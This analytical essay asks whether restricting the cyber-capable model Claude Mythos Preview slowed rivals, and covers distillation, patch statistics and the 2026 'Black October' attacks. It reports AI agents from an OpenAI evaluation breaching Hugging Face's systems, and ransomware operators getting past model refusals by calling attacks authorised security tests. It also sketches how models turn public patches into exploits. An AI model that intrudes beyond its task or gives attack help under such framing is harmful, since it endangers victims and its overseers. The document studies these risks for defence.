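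Exploit writing suits this method because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. GLM-5.2 could already solve 29 of the ExploitGym tasks, so Z.ai did not have to start from nothing. Beren thinks the harder problems are building varied practice environments, stopping the model from cheating in them and making the automatic checks reliable. Z.ai ran short of such environments. A developer has to solve these problems itself. Buying access to Mythos Preview would have helped only in part, for example by letting Z.ai use a stronger model to build environments.

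Interconnected, a newsletter by Kevin Xu, reaches a similar conclusion from visits to Chinese AI companies. Independent companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek rely on distillation because they lack good training data. Alibaba, ByteDance and other large technology companies need it much less because they can draw on data from their own businesses. Xu expects a limited release of Mythos or Fable to be a temporary setback for the companies that rely on distillation.

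Xu and Beren disagree about how easily China could replace the copied data. Beren points to the country's many experts, who could write worked solutions as paid specialists do for American developers. Xu's hosts had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor, but Xu still thinks a proper industry would grow if developers needed one, since the business is cheap to enter. If Xu is right about the present and Beren about the future, losing access to a teacher model would delay the independent companies by some months while they found other data, after which they would progress at their old pace.

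### Progress that needs no access

Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. Claw Times quotes the company as calling the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." The improvement was abrupt. In an experiment on Firefox's script engine, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

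Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement in hacking despite Moonshot's training filter, and this supports Anthropic's account. Any developer that keeps making its models better at programming should expect them to get better at hacking, whether or not it ever has access to Mythos Preview.

If hacking ability grows out of programming ability, a filter is also less effective at slowing rivals, because a rival that copies only harmless programming answers still gains some hacking ability. Project Glasswing blocked this indirect copying by keeping the whole model from everyone except a list of partners. Fable 5's cyber filter does not block it, so the model's separate filter for distillation would have to.

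Falling costs help rivals as well. Pilz and colleagues break the cost of a given performance into two parts. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a standard image recognition task every nine months. If both trends continue together, the cost of reaching a fixed level halves every h months, where

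1/h = 1/9 + 1/24, so h ≈ 6.5

A follower that spends less than the leader, and has no help from the leader's model, reaches the same level later by

lag = h × log₂(R)

where R is the leader's spending divided by the follower's. A follower with half the leader's budget is 6.5 months behind, and one with a quarter is 13 months behind. The rates come from older chips and image classifiers, so they can't predict the lag between today's language models. But the formula has no term for who may use the leader's model, because cheaper chips and better algorithms reach followers anyway.

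Distillation would add such a term. Suppose copying saves a follower a fifth of the cost of each new level. Without it, the follower has to wait until costs have fallen far enough to make up the difference, which takes

6.5 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.1 months

The first step after the loss then takes 2.1 months longer, and later steps take as long as before, so every later level arrives 2.1 months late. A restriction that cut off copying completely would therefore slow this follower only once, as Xu expects. The slowdown would last only if copying saved the follower a larger share of the cost at each new level, so that losing it added more delay each time.

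Leading developers can still stay ahead, partly because they have increased their spending faster than others and stopped publishing many of their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Keeping a training method secret can slow a rival that would otherwise have used it. A developer can do that while selling the finished model to everyone, so this slowdown has little to do with who may use the model.

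A leader's advantage shrinks when extra ability stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs could already do with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Hacking a particular target can have a ceiling too. If a hospital runs software with a well-known, unpatched flaw, a model that can reliably exploit the flaw is as dangerous to that hospital as a much better model. Defenders elsewhere may have stronger models by then, but these protect the hospital only if somebody there uses them.

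### Better tools around weaker models

People can also get more out of a model they already have by building software around it that breaks a job into steps, runs the right security programs, records what has failed and checks the results. With software like this, the small Haiku 3.5 beat larger models in tests.

Tests of GLM-5.2 in June show how much the surrounding software can matter. On the Semgrep test, GLM-5.2 beat the better Claude Code setup by only two points. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 percent, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, which was at least 14 points higher than GLM-5.2.

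Graphistry found something similar with 59 security puzzles. GLM-5.2 solved 28, matching some setups that used closed models. Claude Opus solved 35 when running in Louie.ai, Graphistry's own software. In June, AISLE claimed that its system did better than Mythos in several tests, Axios reported.

All three companies sell the tools they praised. Graphistry also used its best tools with a strong closed model, so its result doesn't show that a weaker model could have done as well with them. Together, the results show that testing a model on its own can understate what its users can achieve, but none shows a weak model writing complete exploits as often as Mythos Preview.

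Information about a flaw can matter as much as tools. CyberGym tested GPT-4.1 with the same tools but different amounts of information about the flaw it had to trigger. The success rate rose from 3.5 percent with the least information to 17.1 percent with the most. An attacker studying a published fix starts with some of that information.

Restricting Mythos Preview doesn't stop developers from improving such tools, because they can build and test them with any model they can get. Withholding a stronger model may give them more reason to do so. With better tools, attackers can gain a capability without a new model, so the actual delay is shorter than the one measured from release dates. Better tools also help the strongest models, so they don't necessarily reduce the leader's advantage.

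A leak can give people access to a restricted model without any progress of their own. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors on the day the company announced it, though reportedly not to hack anything.

### The missing comparison

Researchers can't directly measure whether restricting Mythos Preview slowed rivals, because they can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold it to everyone in April 2026. The nearest substitute is to compare how long rivals took to match restricted models with how long they took to match generally available ones.

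On two kinds of hacking task, rival models took nearly the same time to catch up whether or not the leading model was restricted. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, after 4.3 months, and GLM-5.3 roughly matched the restricted Mythos Preview at writing exploits after 4.7 months. For attacks on networks, GLM-5.2 trailed the unrestricted Opus 4.5 by almost seven months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the restricted Mythos class after 6.9 months.

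The time between models, which the definition of a slowdown depends on, gives the same impression. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and gave Mythos Preview to its partners 61 days later. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June and GLM-5.3 62 days later, on 14 August. Z.ai published the two models' weights 73 days apart, but the extra 11 days are mainly due to its own two-week hold on GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large advance, so Z.ai made more progress than usual in about the same time as Anthropic.

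There is therefore no visible slowdown here, but a moderate one could be hidden. If Z.ai had been able to buy Mythos Preview's exploit answers in April, it might have finished GLM-5.3 in July. The waits were also measured with different tests, and one or two models are too few to establish a normal pace. A release date depends on a company's plans as well as on how fast it can work.

The choice of test can reverse the result. On CyberGym, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored 23.5 percent, GLM-5 scored 43.2, and GLM-5.1, released in April, scored 68.7. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 then gained only 8.5 and 7.3 points, which looks like a slowdown that began just as Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. But high scores leave less room to improve, and on the harder ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many tasks as GLM-5.2. The comparison chart in the UK AISI / CAISI assessment is also inconclusive, because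 Kimi K3's position on it comes from a single 41-task benchmark.

Forecasts are also a poor substitute for observing 2026 without the restriction. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, said in April that other companies would need six to eighteen months to release comparable systems. OpenAI and Z.ai took less time, so Graham underestimated them. But his forecast was for a world with the restriction, so it isn't an estimate of how fast they would have been without it.

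### Telling restriction apart from chip controls

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips as well as to some models, and either limit could lengthen the lag. Fortune (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of evading both limits by distilling Fable 5 and by using Nvidia's GB300 systems in Thailand, which US rules prohibit. If he is right on both counts, the distillation and the chips both helped Moonshot release Kimi K3 sooner, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

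The two limits also affect each other. Interconnects describes buying answers as a way to get more computing power, since the American company's chips produce them. If so, losing access would hurt a developer short of chips more than one with plenty. Anthropic argues that copying at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls also limit distillation. Interconnects expects chip limits to have a much larger effect than limits on copying, and doubts that anyone could easily detect distillation's effect on the gap in months between American and Chinese models.

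One way to separate the causes is to compare skills. A filter on cyber answers withholds examples of hacking but few examples of ordinary programming, while a shortage of chips makes every kind of training harder. The different causes should leave different patterns:

| Cause | Lag in hacking | Lag in programming | Developers most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction delays users but not rivals | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
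| A cyber filter hinders copying | Longer | About the same | Those that rely on distillation |
| Chip controls slow training | Longer | Longer | Those with the fewest chips |

Researchers could then estimate the filter's effect by subtracting one change from the other:

effect of the filter ≈ change in hacking lag − change in programming lag

Suppose the hacking lag grew from five months to eight, while the programming lag grew from five to six. The extra two months would be hard to attribute to chips, but they could still have another cause, such as Chinese developers removing hacking material from training, as Moonshot did. And if copied programming answers also teach hacking, the filter would delay hacking ability less than a complete ban on copying could.

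The hacking lag has not grown so far. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and mid-2026, then stayed broadly the same until December. The fall is not evidence either way about the restriction, because the closed models behind the 2026 estimate came out before April and were on general sale. The steady lag since July is more relevant. It would be expected if the restriction only delayed the spread of these capabilities, but it could also occur if the restriction slowed rivals while better training methods or smuggled chips sped them up by a similar amount.

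The comparison will be harder for models trained after November, when the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models. The pause withholds answers about programming as well as hacking, so either the pause or the chip rules could increase both lags. Comparing developers would then be more useful than comparing skills. If Xu is right about who depends on copying, the pause should set back Moonshot and DeepSeek more than Alibaba and ByteDance, whereas a chip shortage should affect all four according to how much computing power each has.

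## What defenders did with the time

Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview did not visibly slow Anthropic's rivals, so the benefit of the restriction depended mostly on what defenders did before comparable open-weight models arrived. Defenders had 4.7 months before anyone could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and 6.9 months before a downloadable model matched a Mythos-class model at attacking whole networks.

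Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, citing the more than 10,000 flaws its members had found by May. That figure does not show how many of the flaws maintainers fixed, or how many users installed the fixes.

### How far the findings got

Anthropic published a larger count in October. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figures come from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

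Outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' flaws led to a fix. When a company like Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the repair does not appear in Anthropic's public records, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out. More is known about open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models have found there. The table uses its figures for 2 November:

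| Stage | Flaws found by Glasswing's partners | Flaws found by Anthropic in open-source software |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | No total published | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | At least 129,000, by the partners themselves | 6,009, by outside security firms |
| Reported to maintainers | No total published | 5,087 |
| Fixed | No total published | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No total published | No total published |

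Not all of the 5,087 reported flaws are among the 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. Outside firms had checked only the other 1,862, fewer than a third of the number confirmed. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the flaws it knows to be real.

In May, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6 percent, according to the version of the dashboard quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share later doubled to about 12 percent while the number of reports more than tripled, so maintainers were fixing many more flaws than before. The backlog still grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

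Critics have used a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, using the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The dashboard's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to Anthropic's report. That broader count rose by 208 over the same two months, from 421 to 629, so fixes had not stalled. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has its own reasons to be sceptical of Anthropic's, but its figures for the ledger are accurate.

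The September figure is also the best available guide to what the restriction achieved for open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded the 421 fixes on 8 September, eleven days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. By the time attackers could download a model that wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's scans had produced roughly 400 known fixes in open-source projects, some of them for minor flaws.

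Nobody has published how many users have installed these fixes for the flaws found through Glasswing, and that is the most important missing figure. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed the fixes it counts. Fixing a flaw in a library, which is code that other programs include, may require a new release of every program that uses it.

Results were better where the people searching the code could also change it. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. For these businesses, permission to change the code seems to have mattered more than access to the most capable model.

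Even Mozilla's work left flaws in Firefox that a model could find. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 previously unknown ones, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla's earlier fixes may still have removed most of what Mythos Preview could find, since GPT-6 Cyber is a stronger model and some of the 81 flaws may have been in code written after April.

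### Real flaws and useful reports

Outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the open-source findings, or 17 percent, and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real. The confirmed findings include flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer does not intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker could never reach that part of the code.

Claude also rated the flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Of the findings both had rated by September, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories and maintainers put 51.3 percent there, according to Garrity. The gap matters because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

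Anthropic sent 45 more reports to the maintainer of curl, the heavily checked software in which Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw. By early November he had assessed 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Such heavily checked code is probably an unfavourable case, but the result suggests that the 94.2 percent should not be applied to reports that reach maintainers without review. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public because it could no longer handle so many reports privately.

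On 8 October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, but its November dashboard listed only 3,225. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total fell because many findings duplicated others and Anthropic had withdrawn some. Delay also causes waste. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can check the details against the fingerprint once Anthropic releases them, but there is no such check for the partners' 129,000 findings.

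### When a fix helps an attacker

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox's script engine during the patch gap, the time before users install a published fix. On 30 October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could do the same to the whole browser.

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. The Epoch AI team gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some basic tools and only the information public on the day that version was released. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the model worked without human help after an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It had to pick out the changes that mattered for security, choose which flaws to use and build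 the attack. An attack succeeded if opening a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the providers, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The team had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe it the same way.

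The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have some of the same costs, but a gang attacking every new version would pay for the preparation only once.

The six successes were also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, where the team also spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not treat this failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models help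 attackers more than defenders overall.

This creates a difficulty for any effort to fix flaws in bulk. Suppose attackers can turn 1 percent of published fixes into a usable attack before the update reaches users. For a release with n such fixes, the chance that at least one is usable is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each fix had an independent 1 percent chance of being useful to attackers, the chance that at least one was useful would be 24 percent with 27 fixes and 93 percent with 271, the number in Firefox 150. The 1 percent is an invented figure, and real fixes differ greatly in how useful they are. But when a software maker publishes ten times as many fixes and users install them no faster, attackers have many more flaws to try to exploit.

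Leaving the flaws unfixed would usually be worse, because attackers with a good model could find some of them even without a published fix to guide them. But publishing a fix hurts people who install it late, because anybody can then look up a flaw that perhaps nobody knew about before. This is a reason to publish many fixes while the strongest models are still restricted.

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release sooner. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. A fix that became public just after a weekly release would still leave users exposed for seven days, and GLM-5.3 needed at most two days. Keeping source code secret offers limited protection, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos Preview could work back from Windows updates to the flaws they fixed. Mantell and Stewart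 add that phones and router firmware have patch gaps too. Many people never update their routers.

### Patching times against the delay

Whether AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months is long enough for defenders depends on the product. A rough total is

time to protect users = time to write the fix + time for the fix to reach users

In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. Firefox users in Xiao and colleagues' sample then waited a median of 19 days for the update. A plant that patches once a quarter, a schedule that the survey cited by IAPS suggests is common, may wait up to 91 days.

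No figure is available for how long makers of industrial equipment take to write a fix, so the table shows one case where they take two weeks and another where they take 90 days, the time researchers usually allow before publishing a flaw. All figures are in days, with four months counted as 122 days and seven months as 213.

| | Browser | Industrial equipment, fast maker | Industrial equipment, slow maker |
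|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | 14 | 14 | 90 |
| Reaching users | 19 | Up to 91 | Up to 91 |
| Total | 33 | Up to 105 | Up to 181 |
| Left over from four months | 89 | 17 | None: 59 too few |
| Left over from seven months | 180 | 108 | 32 |

The days left over are available for finding the flaw. Even with the four-month delay, the browser maker has almost three months to find it. An equipment maker that writes fixes quickly may have as little as two and a half weeks before its slowest customers run out of time. The slow maker misses a four-month deadline even if it learns of the flaw on the first day.

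These totals are probably too low. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had fixed by May, when most of the flaws reported to them were still unfixed. The browser column also leaves out the added delay for people who don't restart their browser. But weekly releases should have shortened Firefox's 19 days, and a plant can protect unpatched equipment by disconnecting it from the internet.

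Ordinary companies fall somewhere between the two. The credit-rating firm Moody's found in October that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to the magazine Poireault writes for.

Many infrastructure operators had even less time because they got access late. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations* reports that power, water and healthcare had little representation in Glasswing at its launch. The new members from these sectors joined on 2 June, 87 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. On the figures above, even a flaw they found on their first day could take 105 days to fix across plants with a quarterly schedule. They had 155 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, which was enough for the fast maker but not the slow one.

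### Who was left to manage without

Open-source maintainers mostly received reports from Glasswing rather than access to the model. On 8 October, Anthropic began offering them free, regular scans through a service called OSS Scanner. Human review had become the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. Projects that enrol get the model's reports immediately, without human review, and have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms themselves.

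OSS Scanner accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security, and typically excludes new projects and most modified copies of existing ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) also recommends it only for maintainers who already keep up with the serious flaws they hear about. A volunteer with a backlog of unfixed flaws needs money or another programmer more than additional reports. Anthropic partners with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. Z.ai offers to scan maintainers' public code with a GLM model.

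Small organisations and defenders abroad had fewer ways to get access. Most countries still had no member after Glasswing expanded in June, and the US order soon interrupted foreign members' access. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to the Cyber Verification Program instead of waiting for an invitation. Its lowest tier, Defense Access, allows work such as analysing malware, confirming flaws and responding to a break-in. The next tier adds authorised mock attacks, and the highest is for a few organisations that test safety systems.

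The Hacker News reports Anthropic's test of how these tiers affect Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. Without membership, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The test shows that the tiers control who can get help with an attack, but it does not measure how often the safeguards block ordinary defensive work, which a hospital's IT department would want to know before applying.

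### Hugging Face's investigation

A defender may need a model's help before there is time to apply for access. In mid-July, Hugging Face detected an intruder that had broken into its internal systems, taken credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The intruder was an AI agent system whose origin was at first unknown. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had caused the breach during an evaluation for which it had reduced their safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

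The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted a model to reconstruct what had happened, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant sending the model large amounts of real attack material. The commercial frontier models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. According to Open Source For You (2026), these models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

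Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. GLM-5.2 was weaker than the frontier models at finding and exploiting flaws, but it was available and good enough to read logs.

The case is evidence about filters on models that were already on general sale. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic should have withheld Mythos Preview from the public, since Hugging Face did not need that model's rarest capabilities. Hugging Face is also better equipped than most victims, with hardware for large models and staff who run them professionally. A small company blocked by a commercial model could also have downloaded GLM-5.2, but might not have been able to run it before the intruder did more damage.

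Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves, but said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. After the breach, OpenAI admitted the company to its Trusted Access programme. Investigators using that programme still have to send their evidence to OpenAI, whereas with GLM-5.2 the attack data and stolen credentials stayed on Hugging Face's systems.

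## Whether attackers used the capability once it was freely available

Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 since late August 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro since early November. To do damage with such a model, an attacker also needs hardware to run it, enough skill to direct it, a way to reach victims, a way to profit from a break-in and some confidence of not getting caught. If attackers lack any one of these, the capability may cause no harm even after it has spread.

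### Between a model and a victim

Hardware turned out to be a smaller obstacle than some people expected. In April, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* guessed that running a model of that class might take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. That guess assumed eight trillion parameters, and GLM-5.2 has less than a tenth as many. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* said that eight of the newer H200 chips could run it. At the same $100 per chip per day, that would cost $800 a day, or somewhat more because H200s are more expensive. Attackers don't need their own chips anyway, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token.

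An attacker's own skill still matters. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models as unsupervised attackers on a realistic company network. In the first round, 17 got in, but only one completed every stage of an attack. Somebody using one of the others would have to supply the missing skill or find better tools.

Many programs that connect a model to hacking tools are also free. *Who's Hacking with AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counted 154 open-source ones, 14 of which had turned up in real attacks by 26 groups. Developers can't recall these programs once they are published, just as they can't recall published model weights. ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI later warned that copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate,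 FBI alert says* (2026).

An exploit also has to reach its target. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, which works only if the attacker sets up a website and the victim opens it.

Turning a break-in into money takes further work. Suppose a gang breaks into ten companies a month and has enough people to extort twelve. If an AI model raises its break-ins to 100 a month, the gang can extort only two more victims until it recruits people or automates the extortion too. In a similar case in October, an American company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, which replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

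### The forecasts of April 2026

Lambert collected several warnings from the days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that if such abilities spread beyond responsible users, the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe." Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "it would be chaos" and expected attackers to gain zero-days for nearly all the world's software.

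A little over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that these warnings were proving wrong. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the capability level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, but he saw little public sign that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine." He expected that such a release would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than suddenly changing the level of risk.

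The release of GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of the April forecasts. Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers had Mythos Preview when almost nobody had prepared. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 almost five months later, after months of public warnings and after maintainers had fixed roughly 400 of the flaws Anthropic's scans had found in open-source software. A quiet September could mean the forecasts were exaggerated, or that defenders had used the delay well.

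The small number of fixes favours Lambert's reading. Thousands of reported flaws were still unfixed in September, so attackers with GLM-5.3 should still have had many to find. But GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview only at writing exploits, and no open-weight model had yet matched a Mythos-class model at attacking whole networks.

### How long attacks take to surface

A month is also a short time to look for consequences. Ransomware victims learn of an attack when the criminals demand money, but spies try to stay hidden. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign that used its coding agent, and it disclosed the campaign that November. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that the US Air Force found a break-in at its main cloud platform, Cloud One, during upgrades. The intruders had used a software flaw, but it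 was unclear who they were, how far they had got or whether they had taken anything.

A simple model shows how much this delay can hide. Suppose attackers gain a new ability and then break in at a steady extra rate for T days. Each break-in surfaces after a random delay that averages D days and follows an exponential distribution. The share of the extra break-ins that has surfaced by day T is

1 − (D / T) × (1 − e^(−T/D))

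If break-ins took an average of 60 days to surface, only 24 percent of the extra ones would have surfaced after five weeks, and 38 percent after nine. The 60-day figure is invented, and the true average is probably much shorter for ransomware and longer for espionage. But even if break-ins had doubled on the day Z.ai published the weights, reports would have risen only gradually through the autumn.

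### Black October

The quiet ended in October with a wave of severe flaws and attacks that became known as "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, includes under that name events as different as attacks by people using AI, human error, and AI agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

The most prominent event began when two teams of defenders, one from the company Calif and one from Google's Wiz, found a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that they used two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody could work out how to exploit it until the models did, so PHP's maintainers had left it unfixed.

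News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October, and several European governments took websites offline that day. Silcock reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the fix came out. The US agency CISA said the same day that it had seen no exploitation, but five days later it added the flaws to its list of exploited flaws. Some critics thought the danger was exaggerated because the demonstration exploits relied on unrealistic assumptions about the servers.

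Attackers could have used an open-weight model to turn the PHP fix into an exploit, but there is no public evidence that they did. The discovery did not depend on open weights, so Black October would have included its best-known flaws even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a new period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He took reports of strained emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. That interpretation is harder to accept now that some of these responders have had to turn victims away.

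### Why counts of flaws do not measure harm

Lambert also pointed to a chart showing exponential growth in publicly disclosed flaws. That count mostly reflects how hard people are looking. If defenders search more code and report more flaws, it rises even if attackers do nothing new. In the past, attackers have used only a small percentage of disclosed flaws.

A disclosure can still lead to attacks. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code, one day after the flaw became public. The following month, someone tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system project. *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Alpine's staff rebuilt the server and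 found that upgrading GitLab had not fixed the underlying flaw, which was in separate software.

A count of flaws gives the two GitLab cases the same weight as a flaw nobody ever uses. To measure harm, researchers would have to record how many attacks succeeded and what the victims lost.

### Which models attackers used

The known cases of attackers using AI involve closed models at least as often as open-weight ones:

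| Case | Targets | Attackers' model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage, detected September 2025 | About 30 organisations, with a few successful break-ins | Closed (Claude) |
| Suspected Chinese state operation, August 2026 | Several government organisations in one Asian country | Unknown |
| Chinese-speaking hacker, from 25 September 2026 | Over 1,200 websites, with about 100 companies breached | Closed (Claude Code) and open-weight (DeepSeek) |
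| Affiliates of two ransomware groups, reported October 2026 | An estimated 62 organisations | Commercial models on a hosting service; type unclear |
| Attack on the coding platform OpenCode, October 2026 | Accounts of 1.4 percent of users | Unknown |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Unknown; the AI tool they hijacked was Binance's own |

Booz Allen describes the August operation only briefly, as a reported use of autonomous attack software. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) covers a case that is better documented because a security researcher watched it happen. The hacker's agents worked for weeks without further help and broke into companies including the farm equipment maker Deere. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost at about $5,000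 in tokens, or $50 per company. The hacker bought access to the models, so the attacks did not depend on running open-weight models privately.

The ransomware affiliates kept closer control of their AI agent. The security firm SOCRadar found their files on an exposed server, including more than 8,000 messages in 133 sessions. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that the agent carried out the attacks while a human reviewed every step. When a model refused, the operator described the job as an authorised security test and asked again.

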